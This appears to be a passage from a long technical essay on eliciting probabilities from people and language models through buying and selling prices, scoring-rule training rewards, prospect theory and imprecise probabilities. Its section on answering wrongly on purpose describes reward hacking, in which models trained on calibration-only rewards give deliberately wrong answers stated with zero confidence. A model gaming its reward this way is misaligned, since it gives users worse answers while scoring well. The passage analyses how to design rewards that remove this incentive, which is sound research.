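People also misunderstand the rule. In *The qualitative accuracy of the Becker-DeGroot-Marshak method*, Späth (2023) gave 150 laboratory participants an object and asked for their selling price under the rule. Participants who kept the object received a known sum for it, so the best selling price was that sum or one unit more. When the object was worth 60 units, 13.3% of participants named one of these prices, and the average price was 73. When it was worth 30, 5.3% did, and the average was 54. The average price thus differed by 19 units, although the object's value differed by 30.

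Späth cites two earlier experiments of this kind in which 16.7% and 7.9% of participants named the right price, and a field experiment in Uganda in which about 86% bid rationally. Participants who spent longer reading his instructions did better, which suggests that many of the others had not understood them. Sellers who make this mistake ask too much, which can be mistaken for a spread caused by caution or doubt.

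Spelling out the payments may not help. *Nondistortionary Belief Elicitation* (Pęski and Stewart, 2026) cites an experiment by Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson in which people reported their beliefs more accurately when told that honesty would maximise their expected payment than when shown the payment formula. Researchers could try both wordings on a language model. They could also repeat Späth's test by offering the model an object worth exactly 0.60 under the full rule. A selling price of 0.75 would show that the model had misapplied the rule, since neither risk nor uncertainty could explain it.

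### What counts as payment for a language model

When a prompt promises a model money, usually nobody pays it, and it is unclear what the model could do with the money. The payment rule may still change the model's answer because it is part of the prompt. The model might calculate that naming its probability maximises the described payoff, or it might imitate people in the same situation, most of whom, on Späth's evidence, name the wrong price. Yamin and colleagues consider it difficult to give a model credible incentives in a simulation. The payment rule determines which price would be best for someone who wanted the money, but researchers still have to test whether a model names that price.

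When a payment rule serves as a training reward, the training algorithm samples answers from the model, scores each one, and adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. This can work even if the model has no desire for the reward and the rule never appears in its input.

However, training changes the model that the researcher wanted to measure. Suppose a model states 0.90 before training and 0.60 afterwards, and 60% of its answers are right. It now forecasts its own accuracy well, but the researcher can't tell from the new number what probability it was acting on before. Such training is therefore more useful to a forecaster than to a researcher studying the original model.

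### Scoring rules as training rewards

The usual reward for training models to reason is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. A lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, and stated confidence has no effect on the reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a penalty for bad confidence estimates. Their model reasons about a question, gives an answer, analyses its uncertainty and states a confidence q. If x is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the reward is

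x − (q − x)².

This is exactly twice the gain under the random-price rule with uniform prices, for a ticket that pays if the model's own answer is correct. The model is never given a ticket or a price, but the reward trains its confidence as if it were a bid for that ticket.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that many questions were hard to answer with certainty. To measure calibration, they sorted the answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaged the gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size, which gives the *expected calibration error*. Training on correctness alone gave an error of 0.37. That model answered 63.0% of the questions correctly, so claiming certainty on every answer would have given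 about the same error. Training with the new reward gave an error of 0.03, with accuracy almost unchanged at 62.1%.

The improvement came mostly from the reward. When Damani and colleagues asked the model trained on correctness alone to analyse its uncertainty, its error fell only to 0.34. The error of the model trained with the new reward rose only to 0.09 when they stopped it from analysing its uncertainty.

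Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, used a logarithmic reward of ln q for a correct answer and ln(1 − q) for an incorrect one, where q is the model's stated confidence as a probability. The reward is limited at the extremes to keep it finite, but it still penalizes errors near 0 and 1 much more than the quadratic reward does. They describe confidence estimation as a betting game in which a more confident answer is a larger bet, although their model states a confidence from 0 to 10 and does not choose a stake. They trained Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. Its answers were fixed before it stated its confidence, and training adjusted only the confidence, so accuracy stayed at 63%.

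| Study and test questions | Comparison model | Its calibration error | Error with scoring-rule reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, HotpotQA | Trained on correctness alone | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Damani and colleagues, mathematics | Trained on correctness alone | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Damani and colleagues, six other datasets | Trained on correctness alone | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Bani-Harouni and colleagues, TriviaQA | Before training | 0.35 | 0.02 |
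| Bani-Harouni and colleagues, medical exams | Before training | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| Bani-Harouni and colleagues, common sense | Before training | 0.28 | 0.29 |

The mathematics result comes from a separate model trained on mathematics problems. The fourth row covers the kind of question used in training, while the last two cover unfamiliar kinds. In both studies, calibration is much better on familiar questions than on new ones. An average error of 0.21 is still large, and Damani and colleagues found that on unfamiliar questions their model could give mutually exclusive answers confidences that added up to more than 1. Bani-Harouni and colleagues found no improvement in calibration on common-sense questions, although the trained model's confidence was better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Both teams used small models, with at most 9 billion parameters.

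*Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes an open-source system whose reward resembles buying a ticket at one's own price. The system picks an option at random according to its own probabilities and receives the outcome minus that option's probability. An option with a probability of 0.30 earns 0.70 if it is right and loses 0.30 if it is wrong. The training algorithm treats each reward as a fixed number, so it doesn't lower the price to increase the reward, as a human buyer would want to. It only makes well-rewarded options more likely. If the option is right half the time, its average reward is 0.20, which pushes its probability up from 0.30 towards 0.50. On average, the update is half the gradient of the Brier score.

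### Answering wrongly on purpose

A reward for calibration alone can teach a model to give bad answers. Suppose a model's best answer has a 60% chance of being right, and the reward is minus the Brier score. An honest confidence of 0.60 scores −0.24 on average. If the model gives an answer certain to be wrong and states a confidence of 0, it scores 0, the highest possible reward. Pęski and Stewart describe the same trick in experiments with people, who may pick an obviously wrong option and collect payment for knowing it is wrong.

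Damani and colleagues' reward avoids this. When confidence is honest, the reward's expected value is p², which rises with the chance of being right. In the example, the best answer therefore has an expected reward of 0.36, and the deliberately wrong one has 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, worked out which rewards have this property in general. They also trained models on several rewards and found that the models do give deliberately wrong answers on practical datasets when the reward favours them.

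A safe reward can be built from a quiz in which a correct answer earns 1, an incorrect answer loses t/(1 − t), and abstaining earns nothing. A model should answer if its chance of being right is above t. Multiplying the payoffs by 1 − t turns them into 1 − t and −t, the gain and loss on a ticket bought at price t. Tan and colleagues prove that averaging the quiz's payoffs over thresholds, with any nonnegative weights, gives no incentive to answer wrongly. Weights of 1 − t reproduce the random-price rule with uniform prices, and other weights correspond to drawing some prices more often than others. If high prices are drawn more often, a bid that is too high reduces the expected reward more than one that is too low by the same amount. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, rewards weighted towards high or low prices tended to bias models towards underconfidence or overconfidence, respectively.

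Two papers from 2026 extend Damani and colleagues' approach. *RL-ARC* also uses the confidence a model expresses while reasoning, and *Reaching Beyond the Mode* applies reinforcement learning to reasoning about a distribution of possible answers.

### Training on two prices

The rewards in these studies apply to probabilities or confidence ratings. None of the studies trained a model on separate buying and selling prices, though another study may have. The two-quote rule could serve as a reward, but it would behave differently from a one-sided bid.

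If the tickets are on the model's own answers, short selling brings back the incentive to answer wrongly. Suppose the model's best answer is 60% likely to be right. Giving that answer and quoting honest prices earns ½ − 0.24 = 0.26 on average, while giving a deliberately wrong answer and selling short at every price earns 0.50. A bonus of 1 for a correct answer removes this incentive. If the model quotes the same price for buying and selling, its total reward with the bonus is Damani and colleagues' reward plus ½. Tickets on rain don't need the bonus, because the model cannot change the weather.

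The two-quote reward also splits into one part that depends only on b and another that depends only on s. Each part pushes its quote towards the frequency of the event, given the information the model uses. Successful training would therefore close the spread, including any part that reflected doubt or caution in the original model.

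## How non-linear weighting moves buying and selling prices

A payment rule can at best make an agent report its true limits. Those limits depend on how the agent values money, how it weights chances and what it counts as a loss, so even two honest prices may be far from its probability. Suppose the model that would buy a rain ticket at 0.40 and sell one short at 0.46 is reporting its limits honestly. The gap may arise because the model weights probabilities non-linearly, giving a probability p a decision weight w(p) that differs from p. Such weighting can separate the two prices, but it can also move both away from p together, leaving no spread to reveal the error.

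We can see which of these happens by specifying what the agent values and solving for the price at which it is indifferent between trading and not trading. The derivations below are our own unless we cite a source. Most examples use a ticket that pays out with probability 0.1, where the distortions are easy to see.

### Curved utility

In expected utility theory, an agent multiplies the utility of each possible level of wealth by its probability and adds up the results. If utility rises less and less steeply as wealth grows, the agent is risk-averse. The usual measure of the curvature of the utility function u at wealth W is the *absolute risk aversion* A = −u″(W)/u′(W), which is zero when u is linear.

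An agent with wealth W is indifferent to buying a ticket at b when

p u(W + 1 − b) + (1 − p) u(W − b) = u(W).

The purchase adds p − b to the agent's wealth on average, with a variance of p(1 − p). If the stake is small, we can replace u by the first terms of its Taylor series, which gives

b ≈ p − ½A p(1 − p).

A short sale has the same variance and an average gain of s − p, so

s ≈ p + ½A p(1 − p).

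The spread is therefore about A p(1 − p). It comes entirely from the utility curve, because this agent weights probabilities linearly. A risk-seeking agent has a negative A, so its buying price is above its selling price.

An agent with logarithmic utility has A = 1/W. If it has ten times the ticket's prize in cash and p is 0.43, its exact prices are 0.418 and 0.442, which matches the spread the formula predicts. For the spread to reach 0.06, as in the rain example, the agent could have only about four times the prize. With $1,000 and a $1 ticket, the spread would be about 0.0002. Curved utility can therefore explain a visible spread only if the stake is a large part of the agent's perceived wealth, and it is unclear what wealth a language model's prices would reflect when the prompt mentions none.

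The approximation gets worse as A grows. An agent whose A is 1 at every level of wealth would buy our ticket with p = 0.1 at 0.065 and sell it short at 0.159, while the formulas give 0.055 and 0.145.

An owned-ticket sale works differently. An agent that has W in cash and also holds a ticket is indifferent to selling it at a when

u(W + a) = p u(W + 1) + (1 − p) u(W).

If we lower the cash in this equation from W to W − b and set a equal to b, we get the equation for the buying price. So an agent with W − b in cash would sell a ticket it owned for the same price that an agent with W in cash would pay for one. When both have the same cash, the prices differ only because the seller is slightly richer. In the logarithmic example, the agent would sell a ticket it owned for 0.4183 and buy one for 0.4179, a gap about one-fiftieth of the short-sale spread. If A does not change with wealth, there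 is no gap.

A risk-averse agent wants extra money to sell a ticket short, because the sale adds a risk, but will accept a little less for a ticket it already owns, because selling that ticket removes one.

### Rank-dependent weights

John Quiggin in 1982 and Menahem Yaari in 1987 developed models in which the agent distorts probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, credit both, among others, with the idea of applying a weighting function to cumulative probabilities rather than to each outcome's probability separately. With two outcomes, the better one, which has probability p, gets weight w(p), and the worse one gets 1 − w(p). The function w rises from 0 at p = 0 to 1 at p = 1.

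Let utility be linear, so that only the weights matter. For a buyer, the better outcome is that E happens. The purchase is worth

w(p)(1 − b) + [1 − w(p)](−b) = w(p) − b,

and the buying price is w(p). For a short seller, the better outcome is that E does not happen, which has probability 1 − p. The short sale is worth

w(1 − p)s + [1 − w(1 − p)](s − 1) = s − 1 + w(1 − p),

and the short-sale price is 1 − w(1 − p). The spread between them is

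1 − w(p) − w(1 − p).

An agent that already owns the ticket values it at w(p) and will sell it for any larger sum. The lowest price it will accept therefore equals its buying price, whatever the shape of w.

The agent that squared its chances of winning, in the earlier example of the random-price rule, has w(p) = p². It would pay 0.25 for a ticket with an even chance and want 0.75 to sell one short. Its buying price is always too low and its short-sale price always too high, with a spread of 2p(1 − p) between them. The philosopher Lara Buchak defends weights of this general kind as rational in her theory of risk-weighted expected utility, arguing that agents may reasonably differ in how much they care about the worse outcomes of a gamble.

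People's weights usually have another shape. Tversky and Kahneman asked 25 graduate students to choose between gambles and sure sums, and inferred each gamble's certainty equivalent from the choices. The median student valued a 5% chance of $100 at $14 and a 95% chance at $78. To describe such answers, Tversky and Kahneman used the function

w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ).

When γ is 1, the weights are linear. The median γ in their experiment was 0.61 for gains, which gives too much weight to small probabilities and too little to moderate and large ones. A rank-dependent agent with these weights and linear utility would quote the following prices:

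| Probability | Buying price | Short-sale price | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.088 | 0.033 |
| 0.10 | 0.186 | 0.288 | 0.102 |
| 0.50 | 0.421 | 0.579 | 0.159 |
| 0.90 | 0.712 | 0.814 | 0.102 |
| 0.99 | 0.912 | 0.945 | 0.033 |

Both prices are well above the probability p for the ticket with p = 0.1 and well below it for the ticket with p = 0.9. The prices lie on opposite sides of p only when p is between about 0.34 and 0.66. Outside that range, a researcher who treated the two prices as bounds on the agent's probability would exclude its actual value.

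The weighting function makes the spread positive at every probability in the table. Schmidt, Starmer and Sugden (2008) note in *Third-generation prospect theory* that 1 − w(p) exceeds w(1 − p) if and only if the exponent is below 1.

### Distorted prices without a spread

The short-sale spread disappears whenever w(p) + w(1 − p) = 1, and many non-linear functions meet this condition. We can make one by leaving out the outer exponent in Tversky and Kahneman's formula:

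w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ].

When γ is 0.61 and the probability of E is 0.1, an agent with these weights would both buy and sell short at 0.207. That price is about twice the probability, even though the agent names the same price for buying and selling, as de Finetti required, and its prices for E and not-E add up to 1.

This agent can be certain to lose money when there are three outcomes. If a home win, a draw and an away win each have a probability of one-third, it would pay 0.396 for each of the three tickets when it considers them one at a time. It would spend 1.19 in total on tickets that together pay exactly 1.

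Other distortions are harder to detect. In *Nearly-Linear Uncertainty Measures*, Corsato, Pelessoni and Vicig (2019) study prices of the form mp + c, where m and c are constants and the result stays between 0 and 1. The short-sale spread is then 1 − m − 2c whenever neither price reaches 0 or 1. With m = 0.8 and c = 0.1, the spread is zero, and the agent prices a probability of 0.1 at 0.18. Corsato and colleagues find that some of these distorted measures are ordinary probabilities. No combination of bets can then expose the distortion, because the prices are coherent even though they differ from the agent's probabilities.

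The *pari-mutuel model*, which comes from horse-race betting, belongs to the same family and fits the rain example. In this model, a bookmaker sells tickets at (1 + δ)p and buys them at (1 + δ)p − δ, as long as these prices lie between 0 and 1. The quotes of 0.40 and 0.46 imply δ = 0.06 and a probability p of about 0.434.

If w(p) + w(1 − p) is greater than 1, the spread is reversed, so the buying price is above the selling price. An agent with w(p) = √p would pay up to 0.71 for a ticket with an even chance and sell one short for as little as 0.29. A trader could sell it a ticket at 0.70, buy one from it at 0.30, and keep 0.40 whatever happened. This works only if the agent judges each trade on its own, because if it looked at both together, it would see a certain loss and refuse. Corsato and colleagues describe a minimal consistency condition, *2-coherence*, that rules this out by guaranteeing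 a selling price at least as high as the buying price.

These cases all concern short sales. A rank-dependent agent with linear utility never shows a spread when it sells a ticket it already owns, so comparing its buying and selling prices for such tickets can't show how it weights probabilities. In Tversky and Kahneman's case, it would quote 0.186 for both prices at a probability of 0.1.

### Loss aversion

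The agents considered so far care about what they end up with. In prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky introduced in 1979, an agent values gains and losses relative to a reference point, and it counts a loss λ times as heavily as an equal gain. Tversky and Kahneman asked their students how large a gain they would need to accept an even chance of losing $25. The median answer was $61, and for a loss of $100 it was $202. The median λ in their fitted model was 2.25.

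Suppose that the agent has linear weights and a reference point of making no trade. When it buys a ticket at b, it gains 1 − b if E happens and loses b if it does not. It is indifferent when

p(1 − b) = λ(1 − p)b.

Let o be the true odds, p/(1 − p). Then

b/(1 − b) = o/λ.

In a short sale, the gain of s comes when E does not happen, and the loss of 1 − s when it does. The condition is now (1 − p)s = λp(1 − s), and

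s/(1 − s) = λo.

The buying odds are the true odds divided by λ, and the short-sale odds are the true odds multiplied by λ. If λ is 2.25 and p is 0.1, the buying price is 0.047 and the short-sale price is 0.200.

In log-odds, the spread is 2 ln λ at every probability, or 1.62 in this case. The difference between the prices themselves varies, from 0.153 at p = 0.1 to 0.385 at p = 0.5. Loss aversion alone always puts the two quotes on opposite sides of the probability, equally far from it in log-odds. A λ of only 1.13 and a probability of about 0.43 would produce the quotes for rain, so even slight loss aversion could cause a noticeable spread.

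### Weights and loss aversion together

Tversky and Kahneman's full model, *cumulative prospect theory*, combines both effects. It weights gains and losses separately, so in a bet that can win or lose, the two weights need not add up to 1. If the same function w applies to gains and losses, and the value of money is otherwise linear, a buyer is indifferent when

w(p)(1 − b) = λw(1 − p)b.

Birnbaum, Yeary and colleagues (2016), in *Empirical evaluation of four models of buying and selling prices of gambles*, derive the general form of this price for gambles with any two prizes. For a ticket and Tversky and Kahneman's function, it becomes very simple. The denominators of w(p) and w(1 − p) are the same, so their ratio is o^γ, and therefore

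b/(1 − b) = o^γ/λ.

A short seller has the gain when E does not happen, which gives

s/(1 − s) = λo^γ.

With γ at 0.61 and λ at 2.25, the agent would buy a ticket that has a 0.1 probability of paying out at 0.104 and sell it short at 0.371. The buying price is close to the probability only because two errors nearly cancel. Non-linear weighting alone would raise the buying price to 0.207, and loss aversion alone would lower it to 0.047.

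The cancellation is exact only at a probability of one-ninth. At a probability of 0.9, the buying price is 0.629 and the short-sale price is 0.896, so the short-sale price looks accurate instead. A researcher who tested only buying prices for unlikely events might conclude that the agent had no distortion.

Small changes in the assumptions also remove the agreement. Tversky and Kahneman's median γ was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. Using both values gives prices of 0.097 and 0.350 for the same ticket. They also found slight curvature in the value of money, where a gain of x is worth x^0.88 and losses have the same exponent. Including this curvature lowers the prices to 0.073 and 0.331.

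If λ is 1, so that losses count no more than gains, both formulas give the same price, 0.207. The same weighting function gave the rank-dependent agent two different quotes, 0.186 and 0.288, because that agent gives the worse outcome the weight left over from the better one. An agent that follows cumulative prospect theory weights the gain and the loss separately. Each outcome therefore keeps its weight when the agent changes from buyer to seller, and non-linear weights move both prices equally.

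Schmidt and colleagues prove a more general result about an agent that can swap one gamble for another and later swap back, with its reference point moving to whatever it holds. If the same weights and curvature apply to gains and losses, the values of the two swaps add up to (1 − λ) times a positive quantity. When λ = 1, the sum is zero whatever the weights, so the buying price equals the price at which the agent would sell what it has just bought. When λ is above 1, the two prices always differ.

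In people, the evidence favours weighting gains and losses separately. Rank-dependent models imply that anyone who gives an even chance of a gain less than half the weight gives an even chance of a loss more than half, but all 25 of Tversky and Kahneman's students gave less than half the weight to both. It would be unsafe to assume the same of a language model, because Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, fitted this weighting function and λ to seven models and considered the fit unreliable for two of them.

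### The reference point of an owner

Cumulative prospect theory measures gains and losses from a sure amount, but a ticket owner starts with a gamble. One way to apply the theory to owned-ticket sales is to have the agent count only its cash. Keeping the ticket then offers a possible gain and selling it offers a sure gain, so loss aversion doesn't affect the price. With linear value, the owned-ticket price is w(p), or 0.186 in our example. This is higher than the buying price of 0.104 because only the buyer risks a loss.

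Schmidt and colleagues take the ticket itself as the reference point. They call the result third-generation prospect theory, after the original version of 1979 and the cumulative version of 1992. The agent compares selling with keeping in each possible state of the world. If it sells for a and E happens, it is 1 − a worse off than if it had kept the ticket. If E does not happen, it is a better off. It is therefore indifferent when

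w(1 − p)a = λw(p)(1 − a).

This is the same equation as for a short sale. In third-generation prospect theory, an agent's minimum selling price is the same whether or not it owns the ticket. In our example, that price is 0.371.

The state-by-state comparison is important to the theory. In a lottery with 100 numbered tickets and one prize of £100, someone who swaps ticket 1 for ticket 2 has the same chance of winning as before. But they will be £100 worse off than if they had kept ticket 1 if that ticket wins, and £100 better off if ticket 2 wins, so a loss-averse owner should refuse the swap. Schmidt and colleagues cite an experiment by Bar-Hillel and Neter in which people were unwilling to exchange their lottery tickets for equivalent ones, even for a small payment. A theory based only on the probability of each prize would have difficulty describing this, because both tickets would count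 as the same lottery and the owner would have to prefer that lottery to itself.

Asking the model for its price to sell a ticket it already owns can help to distinguish the theories, because they predict different prices. With curved utility or rank-dependent weights, the owned-ticket price is close or equal to the buying price. With the ticket as reference point, it equals the short-sale price. A model that would buy at 0.10, sell short at 0.37 and sell an owned ticket at 0.37 behaves like a loss-averse owner. If it would sell the owned ticket at 0.10, curved utility is a better candidate. However, telling the model "you own this ticket" may not make it treat the ticket as a possession.

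Loss aversion towards an owned ticket can also lead an agent to ask a higher price for the gamble it would turn down in a direct choice, which is how Schmidt and colleagues explain preference reversal. In a direct choice, an agent with linear weights, a λ of 2.25 and an exponent of 0.88 for the value of money prefers an 80% chance of $1.25 to a 20% chance of $5, though each is worth $1 on average. According to their formula, it would demand $1.15 to sell the first gamble and $1.71 to sell the second, because selling the second risks missing a much larger prize.

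This cannot happen when two tickets have the same prize, because the price of an owned ticket then always rises with the probability. That is a good reason to keep the prize fixed when comparing events.

Schmidt and colleagues accept that other psychological mechanisms contribute, and they do not claim that their theory explains every reversal. They note that the effect is usually weaker, and sometimes absent, when experimenters ask for buying prices instead of selling prices, which is roughly what their theory predicts.

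### Different weights for buyers and sellers

*Configural weighting* is a rival explanation that doesn't rely on losses. It holds that buyers give more weight to the lower possible values of a thing, and sellers give more weight to the higher ones. *Empirical evaluation of third-generation prospect theory* (Birnbaum, 2017) describes a 1979 experiment in which Birnbaum and Stegner tested this idea. They gave people estimates of the value of used cars from sources who had examined the cars and who differed in bias and expertise. The participants then judged the most a buyer should pay, the least a seller should accept, or a fair price.

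For two equally likely values x and y, the model sets the price at

½(x + y) + ω|x − y|,

where ω depends on the point of view. If ω is zero, the price is the plain average. Birnbaum and Stegner estimated ω at −0.19 for buyers, 0.06 for sellers and −0.07 for fair prices. If we apply these values to a ticket with an even chance of paying 1, the buying price is 0.31, the selling price 0.56 and the fair price 0.43. Even the neutral judge would underprice the ticket.

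In configural weighting, the seller gives up something they own. A test that Birnbaum and colleagues call *complementary symmetry* can distinguish this theory from Schmidt and colleagues' third-generation prospect theory. The test uses the sum of the buying price of a ticket on E and the owned-ticket price of a ticket on not-E. Under third-generation prospect theory, this sum must be 1 for any weights and any λ. Under configural weighting, it can differ from 1, and with the used-car weights and an even chance it is 0.87.

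For a short sale, the same total of 1 would follow from arithmetic, because the purchase and the short sale are the same bet. When the seller already owns the ticket, the total of 1 is an empirical prediction, and testing it in effect tests whether people treat selling a ticket they own as betting against it.

Birnbaum and colleagues had 66 undergraduates judge 166 gambles as both buyers and sellers. Some gambles were tickets that paid $100 or nothing, with a chance of winning from 1% to 99%. For every participant, the buying price of a ticket and the selling price of its complement added up to less than $100. The average total also varied with the probability of winning, although it should have been constant.

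Birnbaum found the same failure in older data on gambles with two equally likely prizes. When the prizes were $60 and $48, the median buying and selling prices were $50 and $54, for a total of $104. When the prizes were $96 and $12, the median prices were $25 and $50, for a total of $75. Each total should have been $108. The shortfall grew with the distance between the prizes, as configural weighting predicts. The used-car weights give totals of about $106 and $97, so the shortfalls they predict are much smaller than those in the data.

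The ratio of selling to buying price in the undergraduates' judgments was 2.77 at a 1% chance of the higher prize and 1.26 at a 99% chance. These data have no single typical ratio of the kind some economists have looked for. Third-generation prospect theory and configural weighting both allow the ratio to vary.

Birnbaum and colleagues also fitted the theories to 126 average prices. Third-generation prospect theory had a root-mean-square error of about $12.70 with nine free parameters, while the best configural model had an error of about $2.90 with five. However, the experiment was hypothetical, and its instructions asked for the most that a "cautious" buyer should pay. A cautious buyer might bid too little for the totals to reach $100 under any theory. Configural weighting can easily account for this, since it assumes that instructions change the weights, but the size of the shortfall may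 differ for buyers who aren't told to be cautious.

Other results from the same experiment are harder to explain by the wording. Consider these two gambles:

| Gamble | Prizes and chances | Average buying price | Average selling price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | $96 (90%), $14 (5%), $12 (5%) | $35 | $65 |
| Worse | $96 (85%), $90 (5%), $12 (10%) | $54 | $71 |

The first gamble is better in the strict sense that it offers at least as high a chance of reaching any given sum, and for some sums a higher one. Averaged over four such comparisons, 51 of the 66 participants priced the worse gambles higher. Neither cumulative nor third-generation prospect theory can produce this result, whatever its weights. The configural models can, because they weight each listed outcome by its own probability. In the version Birnbaum uses, a probability q starts with a weight of q^0.7. A single 90% chance of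 winning starts with 0.93, but chances of 85% and 5% start with a total of 1.02, so splitting one way to win into two makes a gamble look better.

A ticket has only two outcomes, so the failure does not arise directly. But it suggests a check for language models. A model should give the same price for a ticket that pays out for "rain in the morning" or "rain only later in the day" as for one that pays out for rain.

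For a ticket, one of the configural models has almost the same form as loss aversion. It gives winning a weight whose odds are k·o^γ, where k differs between buyers and sellers. If k is 1/λ for buyers and λ for sellers, these are exactly the odds in third-generation prospect theory with linear value. Configural weighting doesn't require the two values of k to multiply to 1. Using a version of this model with linear utility, Birnbaum and colleagues estimated k at 0.306 for buyers and 1.207 for sellers, with γ at 0.478. The product of the two k values is 0.37, so the buyers' discount was much larger than the sellers' markup, and the true probability no longer lies midway between the two prices in log-odds.

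The fitted model also includes two constants that together multiply every ticket price by 0.916. With these applied, a probability of 0.1 gives a buying price of 0.089 and a price of 0.272 for a ticket already owned. At a probability of 0.5, the prices are 0.21 and 0.50. The sellers' price then almost exactly matches the probability, and nearly the whole gap comes from buyers pricing the ticket too low.

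Birnbaum helped invent the models that perform best in these comparisons, and they were fitted to the judgments of undergraduates who had no money at stake. But every participant's judgments violated complementary symmetry, so it is risky to assume that an owned-ticket price is the same as a short-sale price.

### Prices at a probability of 0.1

The table uses γ = 0.61 and λ = 2.25, except for the configural model, which uses its own fitted values. As before, o is the odds p/(1 − p).

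| Agent | Buying price | Short-sale price | Owned-ticket price | Derivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear utility and weights | p = 0.100 | p = 0.100 | p = 0.100 | Our own |
| Curved utility, with A = 1 at every level of wealth | 0.065, or roughly p − ½A p(1 − p) | 0.159, or roughly p + ½A p(1 − p) | 0.065 | Our own |
| Rank-dependent weights | w(p) = 0.186 | 1 − w(1 − p) = 0.288 | w(p) = 0.186 | Our own |
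| Rank-dependent weights with w(p) + w(1 − p) = 1 | 0.207 | 0.207 | 0.207 | Our own |
| Loss aversion, linear weights | Odds of o/λ: 0.047 | Odds of λo: 0.200 | 0.200 if the ticket is the reference point, 0.100 if cash is | Our own; ticket as reference point from Schmidt and colleagues |
| Loss aversion and non-linear weights | Odds of o^γ/λ: 0.104 | Odds of λo^γ: 0.371 | 0.371 if the ticket is the reference point, 0.186 if cash is | Our own; general buying price from Birnbaum and colleagues, ticket as reference point from Schmidt and colleagues |
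| Configural weighting | 0.089 | No prediction | 0.272 | Our calculation from the fit by Birnbaum and colleagues |

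## Other reasons why buying and selling prices differ

An agent that values money linearly and doesn't over- or underweight probabilities can still quote a buying price of 0.40 and a selling price of 0.46 for the rain ticket. It may have no single probability of rain, or it may suspect that whoever accepts its offer knows more about the weather. A language model may also be imitating how people haggle or answering differently each time, and the right correction depends on which of these causes the difference.

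### Imprecise belief

Peter Walley's *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) drops de Finetti's requirement of a single price. Walley calls the agent's highest buying price its *lower prevision* and its lowest selling price its *upper prevision*. For a ticket that pays 1 if E happens and 0 otherwise, these prices are the agent's lower and upper probabilities of E.

Buying and selling prices can differ because an agent has a set of probabilities, called a *credal set*, rather than a single probability. Suppose an agent considers every probability of rain from 0.40 to 0.46 reasonable, and trades only if none of them gives it an expected loss. It will buy a contract that pays 1 if it rains for at most 0.40, and sell it short for at least 0.46. At 0.43, buying has an expected loss if the probability is 0.40, and selling has one if it is 0.46, so the agent does neither.

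The price at which an agent will sell a ticket it already owns depends on how it handles differences between the probabilities in its set. If it sells only when selling is better under every probability, it keeps the ticket at any price below 0.46. If it ranks its options by their worst expected value, keeping the ticket is worth 0.40, so it sells for anything more. Under either rule, the agent buys a ticket for at most 0.40 and sells one short for at least 0.46.

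A range can express how much the agent knows. *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities* (Yang, Muandet and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a match between England and Wales. A forecaster might call the teams equally likely to win because it knows they are well matched, or because it knows nothing about either. It would give the same single probability in both cases, but a much wider range in the second.

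Leamer wanted published spreads to show the state of knowledge in a whole field. Under his scheme, a journal would automatically print any bid above the standing bid and any ask below the standing ask, and readers could trade at those prices. As the field progressed, the interval would narrow and move towards 0 or 1. But he admitted that strategic considerations would affect the quotes, and that the wealthy, rather than the informed, might set them, so the spreads would not measure the imprecision of beliefs alone.

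### Paying for an honest interval

Scoring rules like the Brier score reward an honest probability, but *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) reviews several proofs that no fixed scoring rule of the usual kind can do the same for an honest interval. A report's expected score depends on which probability in the forecaster's interval is used to calculate it. One report may score better than another under some of these probabilities and worse under others, so the forecaster cannot tell which is best.

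Under the random-price rule for two quotes, an agent with a range of probabilities can do better by hiding that range. Suppose an agent's probabilities for rain run from 0.40 to 0.46. If it considers each possible price separately, it will quote 0.40 and 0.46. If it judges the whole arrangement by its lowest expected gain across those probabilities, it does better to quote 0.46 on both sides, which guarantees an expected gain of at least 0.2516, compared with 0.2498 for quoting 0.40 and 0.46. A researcher would then see no spread and wrongly conclude that the agent had a precise probability of 0.46.

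Singh and colleagues solve the problem by involving the person who will use the forecast. This user has several rules for reducing a set of probabilities to a decision, such as averaging them or preparing for the worst case. The forecaster learns how likely the user is to apply each rule, but not which one the user will apply. Scoring the report under a randomly chosen rule can then make the forecaster's honest set of probabilities the single best one to report.

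### Intervals from language models

Yang and colleagues asked models directly for probability intervals. For each candidate answer to a question, their main prompt asked for the smallest probability the model considered plausible and the largest it considered defensible. Another prompt, named after de Finetti, asked for the most the model would pay for a ticket that pays $1 if the answer is correct, but required the prices across all answers to add up to exactly $1. An agent with imprecise beliefs would bid less than $1 in total, so this requirement removes the evidence of imprecision.

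Yang and colleagues first tested whether the intervals respond to uncertainty about a rule rather than to randomness in its output. GPT-5-mini had to work out how a code transformed words from examples in which some letters had randomly changed to lower case. These changes made several outputs possible even for someone who knew the code. With 80 examples, raising the rate of lower-case letters from 0 to 50% increased the uncertainty in the betting prices but left the intervals' width almost unchanged. When they instead fixed the rate at 25% and added examples, the intervals narrowed as the model's errors declined. The model's ordinary stated confidence did not follow its errors in this way.

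The advantage was smaller on real questions. Yang and colleagues used three sets of 200 questions and measured how well each method separated right answers from wrong ones, on the same scale as Kumaran, where 0.5 is chance. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, intervals scored between 0.71 and 0.79, 0.04 to 0.05 better than ordinary stated confidence. For GPT-5, the two methods differed by no more than about 0.01, and stated confidence did slightly better on one set.

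On ambiguous questions, the models' own answers most often matched the one with the highest lower probability. A cautious decision rule would choose the same answer, so the lower bounds have some connection with the models' behaviour. But the experiment involved no trades, so it did not establish whether a model would buy at its lower probability and sell at its upper one.

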